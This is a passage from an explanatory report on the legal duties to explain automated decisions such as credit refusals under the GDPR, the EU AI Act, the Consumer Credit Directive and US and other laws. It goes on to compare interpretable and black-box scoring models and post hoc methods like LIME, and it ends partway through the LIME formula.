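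The second change could matter a great deal to banks. Alice can now argue that her bank did not need to automate its decision, because loan officers assessed applications for decades. Under the proposal, that argument would probably fail, though she could still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change, and in the meantime the CJEU's interpretation applies to the existing text.

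### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The compliance officer next has to check whether the software is an AI system. The AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It generally doesn't cover programs that apply rules written entirely by people. The points table in the earlier example, with weights that staff chose by hand, would probably not be AI, and neither would a rule that blocks any driver whose rating falls below a fixed number. Article 22 can still apply to both.

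For software that is AI, Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class. One covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Many medical devices qualify. The other route covers uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
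- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III covers only the specific uses it names within each area. A bank's marketing software is not high-risk just because banks also score credit.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed guidance on both routes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, but the Commission still lists the text as a draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version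 by the end of the year. Even so, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expect the draft to influence regulators (*AI Act Update*, 2026).

Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, which regulators can infer from instructions, technical documents and advertising. If a provider presents a general-purpose product, such as a chatbot, as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat those uses as intended. Terms of service that forbid use in recruitment would not help a provider whose advertisements show the product ranking job applicants. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), calls this approach a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules.

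A deployer can also change a system's class. If a provider has genuinely excluded recruitment from a chatbot's intended uses and an employer sets it up to rank CVs anyway, the employer may have changed the intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties.

If a loan officer has real authority over a decision, it can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the scoring system remains high-risk under the AI Act because its purpose has not changed. The European Commission points out that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in any case. A bank that tries to avoid Article 22 by putting a person in charge of every refusal should therefore still expect the AI Act to apply. According to Simon and colleagues, software that scores CVs for suitability is also high-risk under the draft, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

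The limits of the credit category are less obvious. A credit score can be a label or a ranking as well as a number. The draft excludes systems that assess only companies, as well as sole traders' scores based only on business data. It also connects credit scoring to "essential" services, which include mortgages but, according to Simon and colleagues, not premium credit cards. The final guidelines may change these boundaries.

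### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system that does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system has to meet one of four conditions, which the European Commission wants regulators to interpret narrowly.

| Condition | Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking documents or marking them "less useful" |
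| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed checks with earlier practice, for a person to review | Proposing the outcome of a live case |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions an official may need | Recommending how to decide the case |

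Providers judge for themselves whether they meet a condition, and must document that assessment before putting the system on the market. They cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into small parts, because the draft treats components that together materially influence a decision as one system. This includes AI agents that pass tasks to each other.

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. This excludes many systems used in critical decisions, because estimating whether someone will repay, perform well or commit fraud is usually profiling. In the SCHUFA case, it was undisputed that credit scoring is profiling. Simply classifying people by age or height may not be profiling if nobody uses the classification to predict or judge anything about them.

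The rule also protects people other than the applicant. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses AI to check whether its recruiters have departed from their usual hiring patterns. This use could meet the third condition in the table, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is profiling them and remains high-risk.

### When the AI Act's rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards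 for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

AI systems already on the market before the cut-off date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The cut-off is 2 August 2026 in the draft guidelines, but these predate the final Omnibus, so providers should check the date in the amended Article 111.

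The date for Article 86 is harder to establish. This article gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not have to be solely automated, so Alice could use Article 86 even if a loan officer had genuinely considered her application.

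The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended Article 113, shows that the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026 and that the delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since then. But Article 6, which makes an Annex III system high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections.

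The more convincing reading is that Article 86 has little or no practical effect until 2 December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until then. Alice could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that the legislators could have delayed Article 86. A court might accept this, so a cautious bank would prepare now to answer requests for an explanation. If the refusal was solely automated, the bank already owes her information under the GDPR.

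### Triggers in other countries

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give them specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for reasons. This duty applies however the lender reached its decision, so the lender does not need to work out whether its model counts as AI or how much its staff contributed. The act covers only credit, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice when lenders, employers or landlords act against someone because of a consumer report.

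California's regulations on automated decision-making are closer to Article 22. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Many bank loans may also be exempt because California's privacy law excludes personal information that federal financial privacy law covers.

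Colorado's 2024 AI law is broader. As passed, it covered any system that made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one, so a system that scored loan applicants could be covered even if a loan officer made the final decision. The legislature later postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026, and efforts to rework the law continued that year. Anyone making decisions about people in Colorado should therefore check the current text, not summaries of the 2024 version.

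The UK has kept most of the EU's test for which decisions are covered but relaxed the rules that apply to them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with the main changes taking effect in February 2026. The statute now covers significant decisions taken without "meaningful human involvement". A British bank no longer needs one of the three EU exceptions for an ordinary automated refusal, as long as it tells Alice about the decision and lets her comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. The UK has no equivalent of Annex III, and in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill that would regulate systems according to risk.

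Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, relies on a list of uses. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in areas including healthcare, hiring and loan screening. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A separate data protection law gives Koreans rights over fully automated decisions, so a company there has to check whether each law covers a decision, much as it would in the EU.

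### Four cases

| Case | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credit agency's score | Applies if lenders draw strongly on the score | High-risk; no exemption, because scoring is profiling | US lenders owe reasons for a refusal; South Korea lists loan screening |
| A filter that ranks or rejects CVs | Applies to people rejected without meaningful review | High-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice | California's rules apply if there is no adequate human involvement; South Korea lists hiring |
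| An emergency triage tool | Applies if staff follow the tool without exercising judgement; health data bring stricter conditions | High-risk under Annex III, and possibly also as a medical device under Annex I | UK restrictions are tighter for health data; South Korea lists healthcare |
| Automatic suspension of a driver | Applies, according to the Dutch authority; Uber has appealed | High-risk if AI evaluates the driver; a fixed rule written by people is probably not AI | California's rules cover suspensions without adequate human involvement |

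With the CV filter, it matters which applicants the recruiter considered, not only whether a recruiter was involved. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and the recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications. Those 20 people get a human decision, but the other 480 are rejected because of a ranking that nobody reviewed, so for them the decision may well be solely automated.

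The reason a medical tool is classed as high-risk affects both when the rules apply and what rights patients have. Annex III names emergency triage, so a triage tool comes under the rules in December 2027, and patients can use Article 86 to request an explanation. A diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device has until August 2028, and Article 86 does not cover it. Its patients would have to rely on the GDPR or national medical law for an explanation, even if the tool affected their treatment just as much.

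## What must be explained, and to whom

Once Alice's bank knows that EU law covers its refusal, it has to work out what the law requires for the loan officer, for Alice and for the regulator. An explanation that suits one of them will often be useless to the others.

### Instructions for the bank's staff

If another company built the scoring system, the loan officer depends on that company to tell her how to read the score. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of every high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The officer's employer should therefore have the instructions before she makes her first decision, although these duties don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

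The European Commission's online copy of the amended *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or put people's rights at risk, and to describe the measures for human oversight. Good instructions might warn the officer that scores are less reliable for people who have recently moved to the country, so she knows to look more closely at their bank statements.

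Some items on the list are conditional. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe, though it would still have to make the output interpretable. Article 13 also ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in one section of the Act, which includes oversight and log-keeping but not the duty to explain a decision to the affected person. A bank could therefore receive instructions that comply with Article 13 and still be unable to tell Alice why it refused her.

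### Evidence for regulators

Regulators can get far more detail than staff or applicants, and they don't have to wait for a complaint. According to Taylor Wessing's summary, *Obligations on providers*, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation showing that the system complies with the Act before it goes on the market. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and the test results. This is close to the record of developers' choices that Selbst and Barocas wanted, except that Alice has no right to see it. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and hand it over if an authority makes a reasoned request. Small companies may use a simplified form.

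High-risk systems must also log events automatically. *Article 26* of the amended Act, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

Data protection authorities have a separate power under the GDPR to obtain any information they need for their work. They can use this power to examine a credit model whether or not the AI Act covers it. A company can hardly refuse them on grounds of secrecy, because their staff have a legal duty of confidentiality.

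### Three rights for the affected person

Alice may have up to three rights to an explanation. The newest comes from the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied through national law since 20 November 2026. Its Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), covers lenders' checks on whether a borrower can repay. The AI Act contains an equivalent right in *Article 86* (European Commission).

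| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Credit directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with serious effects | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with serious effects that the person considers harmful | A creditworthiness check that involves automated processing of personal data |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data | The deployer | The lender |
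| Content | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision |
| Timing | Within a month of a request, or three months in complex cases; similar information is also due around the time of data collection | No deadline | No deadline for the explanation, but the lender must announce a refusal without delay |
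| Main exceptions | Other people's rights, including trade secrets, after a balancing exercise; limits set by law | Critical infrastructure; limits set by law; rights that other EU law already provides | Mortgages and most loans above €100,000, which fall outside the directive |

Of the three, the credit directive covers borrowers in the widest range of cases. It applies whenever the credit check involves automated processing, even if a loan officer approves each refusal. It also forbids lenders to use sensitive data, such as health data, or data from social networks. If the bank tells Alice that her activity on a social network lowered her score, it is telling her that it broke the law.

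Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 therefore does not apply to credit scoring, where Article 18(8) applies instead. This seems right for the score itself. But if the bank refused Alice partly because of a limit on lending to new customers, which is unrelated to her creditworthiness, that limit would be one of the "main elements" of the decision, and Article 86 might still entitle her to hear about it.

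Article 86 matters more for decisions outside credit. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after seriously considering an AI system's score, Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR does not. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86 to have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. This argument is more convincing for fully automated decisions than for the many decisions that people make with a system's help.

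A more practical weakness is that Article 86 sets no deadline. It also does not say what a deployer must do if it believes it owes no explanation. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, wants official guidelines to fill both gaps. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks that deployers explain decisions without waiting for a request, and that they give reasons within a short, fixed period if they refuse a request.

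### The dispute over the GDPR

Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding in itself. The binding articles refer instead to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* describes the two sides of the debate. Goodman and Flaxman, and Selbst and Powles, argued that the duty to give meaningful information, combined with the safeguards in Article 22, amounted to a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the binding text contained no such right, only a narrower right to be told that an automated system exists and how it works in general. Under that right, Alice could learn that the bank's model considers income and payment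 history, but not which of them led to her refusal.

Kaminski took a middle position, arguing that the GDPR creates layers of transparency, with meaningful information for individuals and deeper access for regulators and outside experts.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The case that settled most of this dispute began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, which found her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her.

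Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 the court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The information the company gave her, including a score, also showed that she had very good credit standing, so something else must have led to the refusal.

The company disclosed nothing more after losing, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment because it thought CK had received enough information. She challenged that decision in another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should give her the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought it should provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding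 year, so that CK could check her own. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Recital 71 is not binding, but this did not matter because the court used it to interpret an article that is. The court disagreed with the sceptics about what "meaningful information" requires, though they were right that no article states the right explicitly.

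The company has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The word "actually" matters for CK because Dun & Bradstreet reported a favourable result even though its profiling led to a refusal. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that the company must explain that profiling and that she is entitled to understand the discrepancy.

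Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy this duty, because the CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that a company could instead tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The court presents this counterfactual explanation as one suitable method but does not require it. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, describes it as a good method and adds that the ruling could help courts interpret Article 86.

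Simple explanations are harder to check. CK might understand that a different address would have got her the contract but have no way of knowing whether that was true. The expert's list would have let her test the calculation, but it would also have exposed other people's scores. Under the ruling, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. This arrangement resembles Kaminski's layers, since CK gets an account she can understand but has to rely on an official to verify it.

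### Specific reasons in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders must give applicants they refuse specific reasons, but they don't have to explain how their models work. The reasons come in an adverse-action notice, or later if the applicant asks for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally requires the notice within 30 days of a completed application. The lender must state the principal reasons for the refusal, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the required score.

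Under the US rule, a lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Its notice can give "length of employment" as a reason without further explanation, while an EU bank would have to tell the applicant how it used that information. But the US lender must name a factor that was a principal reason for its decision, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

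There is now less federal guidance on applying these rules to AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents. A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), told lenders not to tick a reason on a sample form if it did not accurately describe why they had refused someone.

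Both circulars interpreted existing duties, and withdrawing an interpretation doesn't change the statute or Regulation B. A lender should therefore rely on the regulation and its official commentary. These could change too, because the CFPB is reviewing its rules to reduce the burden on companies, according to its *Rules & Policy* page.

### A bad refusal letter and a better one

Suppose Alice applies to an EU bank for a loan of €8,000, and its system refuses her automatically. The bank might send her this letter:

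> Thank you for your application. Unfortunately, we cannot offer you a loan at this time. We use an advanced scoring model that considers income, employment, payment history and many other factors. Your application did not reach the score we require. We cannot provide further details because our model is confidential.

The first sentence of the letter is a courtesy and meets no duty. The second tells Alice about the refusal, as the credit directive requires. The third suggests that processing was automated but describes only the model in general, not her own case. The fourth adds nothing she can check and would not count as a specific reason in the United States. In the last sentence, the bank claims to settle a question that is for an authority or a court to decide. The letter also doesn't tell her that she has a right to a human assessment or how to contest the decision.

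German regulators have fined companies for failing to explain automated decisions adequately. In Berlin, a bank refused a customer with a regular high income and a good credit score. When he asked why, it gave him only general information about its scoring method, according to MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine for violating GDPR*. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports a fine of €300,000. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined another financial company €492,000 because the company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit and did not adequately answer their requests for reasons. The authority's announcement, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), adds that the company accepted the fine, which would have been higher if it had not cooperated.

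A better letter to Alice might contain these sentences:

| Sentence | Duty it meets |
|---|---|
| "We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000." | Credit directive: notice of refusal |
| "An AI system assessed your application and refused it without a member of staff being involved." | Credit directive and GDPR: the use of automated processing; from December 2027, also the AI Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is in use |
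| "It used the income and debts you reported and a payment record from a credit agency." | GDPR and credit directive: which data the bank used |
| "Your score was too low mainly because loan repayments take up 46% of your income and because the agency's record shows a missed payment in March." | GDPR and credit directive: how the bank used the data; also specific enough for a US notice |
| "Without the missed payment, the system would have approved the loan." | GDPR: the effect of a change in the data, as the CJEU suggests |
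| "The score may be wrong if the agency's record contains a mistake." | Credit directive: the risks of automated processing |
| "This refusal does not affect your current account." | GDPR: consequences for the person |
| "You can ask a member of staff to reassess your application, give them your point of view and contest the decision by replying to this letter." | Credit directive and GDPR: human intervention and review |
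| "You can get free debt advice from the service listed below." | Credit directive: referral to debt advice, where relevant |

The bank could lawfully leave the middle sentences out of its first letter and wait for Alice to ask for an explanation. Including them lets her see immediately that she needs to check the agency's record. If she didn't miss a payment in March, she can now prove it.

### When the supplier holds the evidence

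The bank can name the missed payment only if it knows what the system did on the day it refused Alice. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong* that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often record the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings, thresholds or any later processing that shaped the result. If the supplier updates the model in September, the bank may be unable to reproduce a refusal from May.

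The bank still has to explain its decision, whoever built the model, because Article 86 places the duty on the deployer and the credit directive places it on the lender. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes that US lenders have the same duty. The bank must not offer a plausible guess, because it has to describe what the system actually did.

The bank can ask the supplier for the missing information. If the supplier refuses, a loan officer could reassess Alice's application using evidence the bank does hold, and explain the new decision to her. This might solve Alice's problem, but the bank still could not explain the first refusal or similar ones. Nannini reports a stricter view from Selbst and Powles, who suggest that the GDPR prohibits an organisation from using a system it cannot explain.

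The AI Act helps only partly. Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The article also protects trade secrets, and the official model terms for these agreements are voluntary. A bank that only deploys the system is not a party to the agreements. It also only has to keep the logs under its control, so it has to secure access to the rest in its own contract with the provider.

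Regulators can also pursue both the company that produces a score and the company that uses it. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency KSV1870 and the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft to disclose information after the supplier automatically rejected a customer because of the agency's score, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. Ordering both to disclose addresses the CJEU's concern in SCHUFA about the gap between the agency, which understood the score, and the bank, which dealt with the applicant.

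To reconstruct Alice's refusal later, the bank would need to keep or be able to obtain:

- the data the system received about her, with the source and date of each item
- the model version and its settings, including the prompt and any retrieved documents if the system used a language model
- the score, the threshold in force that day and any rules the bank applied afterwards
- the reasons it gave Alice and the method it used to produce them
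- the name of anyone who reviewed the refusal, what they saw, and whether they had the authority and time to change it

Ordinary logs often miss the last item, whether a person was able to intervene. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log of actions cannot establish this. It may show that an officer clicked "confirm" at 10:02, but not whether she was allowed to click anything else. Janssen supports the argument with constructed examples and a plan for an experiment, but has not yet reported results. The argument concerns only yes-or-no findings about particular events, so a log that established whether the officer could intervene could still fail to explain the score.

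Six months of logs may not be enough either. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the CJEU's ruling on what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. The GDPR forbids the bank to keep personal data longer than it needs them, but the bank has a good reason to keep the records of a refusal for as long as it can realistically expect complaints and lawsuits. The bank's contract should also require the supplier to keep old versions of the model for the same period and rerun them on request.

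## Choosing a model and a way to explain it

Alice's bank can keep perfect records of its decision to refuse her and still be unable to explain it, because nobody may be able to follow what the model did with her data. The bank can avoid this by using an interpretable model, or it can use a more complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. The bank should choose before it builds or buys the system, because the choice affects every explanation it gives afterwards.

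### Models that staff can read

Most regulated consumer lenders already use an interpretable model. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression had become the industry default by the 1990s and remains so today. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of repayment. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) lists other interpretable options, including decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, and rule lists, which apply a few if-then rules in order.

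Additive models are more flexible than logistic regression because they replace each fixed weight with a curve:

> score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(card utilisation) + f₃(missed payments)

Card utilisation is the share of an applicant's credit card limits that she is using. The curve f₂ might show that utilisation has little effect on the score below 50% and a large effect above it. Staff can plot each curve, and because the score is a sum, they can see exactly how much each input added or subtracted. Some additive models also have terms for pairs of inputs.

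The main complex alternative in credit scoring is boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) counts XGBoost, a popular version, among the best-performing black boxes for credit. Nobody can read hundreds of trees at once, so researchers often pair these models with SHAP, a post hoc method.

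### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. A second model that imitates a black box cannot match it everywhere, because if it did, an institution could use it in place of the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the institution may not know which.

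Even an imitation that gives the same answers as the original model may reach them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the tool that rated Eric Loomis as high risk. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear imitation could give weight to race even if COMPAS does not use it. This makes the imitation poor evidence of how COMPAS works, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

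Complexity also causes mistakes in ordinary use. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. The tool also ignores how serious the current crime is. A judge who cannot see how it calculates the score may not realise this, and so may not know how far to adjust the score.

On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule list made about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising

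> share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A readable list can still be unfair. This one counts youth and sex against people, though a defendant could see that and object.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. A limited dataset often allows many different models that perform almost equally well. The larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. By this argument, an accurate simple model probably exists, but finding it isn't guaranteed and may take more computing time and expertise than training a black box.

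Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for some high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. A bank could adopt the weaker rule without a law by asking its supplier to compare the black box's accuracy with that of interpretable methods before signing a contract.

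### How much accuracy a bank might lose

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but mainly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as the income and payment history in credit data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model won a prize.

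Other evidence favours complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles (combinations of many models) gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. A gain that size could be worth a great deal to a large lender.

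The size of the gap depends on which interpretable model the bank tries. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared logistic regression with the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that includes pairs of inputs. On three yes-or-no prediction tasks, AUC rose from 90.7% to 92.9%, from 82.5% to 83.1% and from 85.5% to 86.5%, though the last gain was well within the variation between test runs. In predicting bicycle rentals, where the inputs interact strongly, the typical error fell from 142 to 49. None of these tasks used credit data, but a bank that compares its neural network only with logistic regression may attribute to complexity a gain that an interpretable model could also have achieved.

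*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a newer generation of additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. The 2026 paper also tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In yes-or-no classification, it found no stable ranking of the methods, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would perform best. A bank therefore has to try several methods on its own data.

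Complex models have improved too. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 tasks, found that some neural networks now match or beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. The FICO result therefore may not hold for a bank with richer data or a newer model.

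An interpretable model can also be hard to read in practice. Koike argues that the curves of an Explainable Boosting Machine can be so jagged that staff cannot check them against what they know about the subject. His own model allows only curves shaped like smooth hills and valleys, and it performed about as well as standard additive models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) adds that several additive models can be equally accurate but have visibly different curves. The bank can choose whichever of these models its staff understand best, but it must explain Alice's refusal using the model it used to make that decision.

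### When a complex model may be fairer

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue that requiring simple models can leave both lenders and regulators worse off. They imagine a regulator who cannot take in a lender's whole model. The regulator can insist on a model simple enough to read in full, or allow a complex one and restrict what a short summary of it may show. In their mathematical analysis, insisting on a simple model can be the best policy only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe than the difference between it and the lender's preferred model.

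The test used credit bureau data on more than 200,000 borrowers and boosted trees with more than 500 inputs. The regulator in the test wanted similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants.

| Policy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Complex model, no restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple model with a few inputs | about 3.5 points |
| Complex model, restricted by a general summary | 0.9 points |
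| Complex model, restricted by a summary of the inputs most related to group differences | close to zero |

The simple model also predicted default considerably less well. The regulator did best with a summary designed around its own concern, because a general summary describes what drives the model on average and can miss the part that disadvantages minority applicants.

This is a good argument against requiring very simple models, but only a partial answer to Rudin. The simple model here was a linear regression on a few inputs, and a modern additive model might have come much closer to the boosted trees. The summaries also served a regulator who wanted to change the lender's behaviour across all applicants. Alice needs the reasons for one refusal, and she may learn nothing about it from a summary that makes the lender fairer overall.

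For decisions like Alice's, an interpretable model is the better default, because the bank can read the reasons from the model itself. A bank that wants a more complex model should first compare it with a well-built interpretable one on its own data, and then decide whether any gain justifies explanations that are only approximate.

### One refusal, worked through

A small invented model illustrates what each post hoc method produces. It takes three inputs and outputs the log-odds of repayment, which are the natural logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of repayment.

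> log-odds of repayment = 1.0 + 0.05 × (income − 40) − 0.04 × (utilisation − 30) − 0.6 × (missed payments − 1)

Income is in thousands of euros a year and utilisation is a percentage. The numbers 40, 30 and 1 are the averages among applicants, so an average applicant has log-odds of 1.0, or a 73% chance of repaying. The bank approves anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.847.

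Marta, another applicant, earns €34,000, uses 55% of her card limits and has missed one payment. Her log-odds are

> 1.0 + 0.05 × (−6) − 0.04 × 25 − 0.6 × 0 = 1.0 − 0.30 − 1.00 − 0 = −0.30

That is a 43% chance of repayment, so the bank refuses her. This model is interpretable, so the bank could read the reasons for the refusal directly from the formula. If we treat the model as a black box, we can compare each method's answer with the true reasons.

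### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the outputs of the model and can therefore explain any kind. A complex model may follow a winding boundary between approval and refusal, but close to one applicant a straight line may describe it quite well. To explain a refusal, the bank would:

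1. create many imaginary applicants by changing the real applicant's inputs
2. run each one through the model and record the output
3. give more weight to those who most resemble the real applicant
4. fit a simple linear model to the weighted results, using only a few inputs
5. report the weights of that simple model as the explanation

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

> L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

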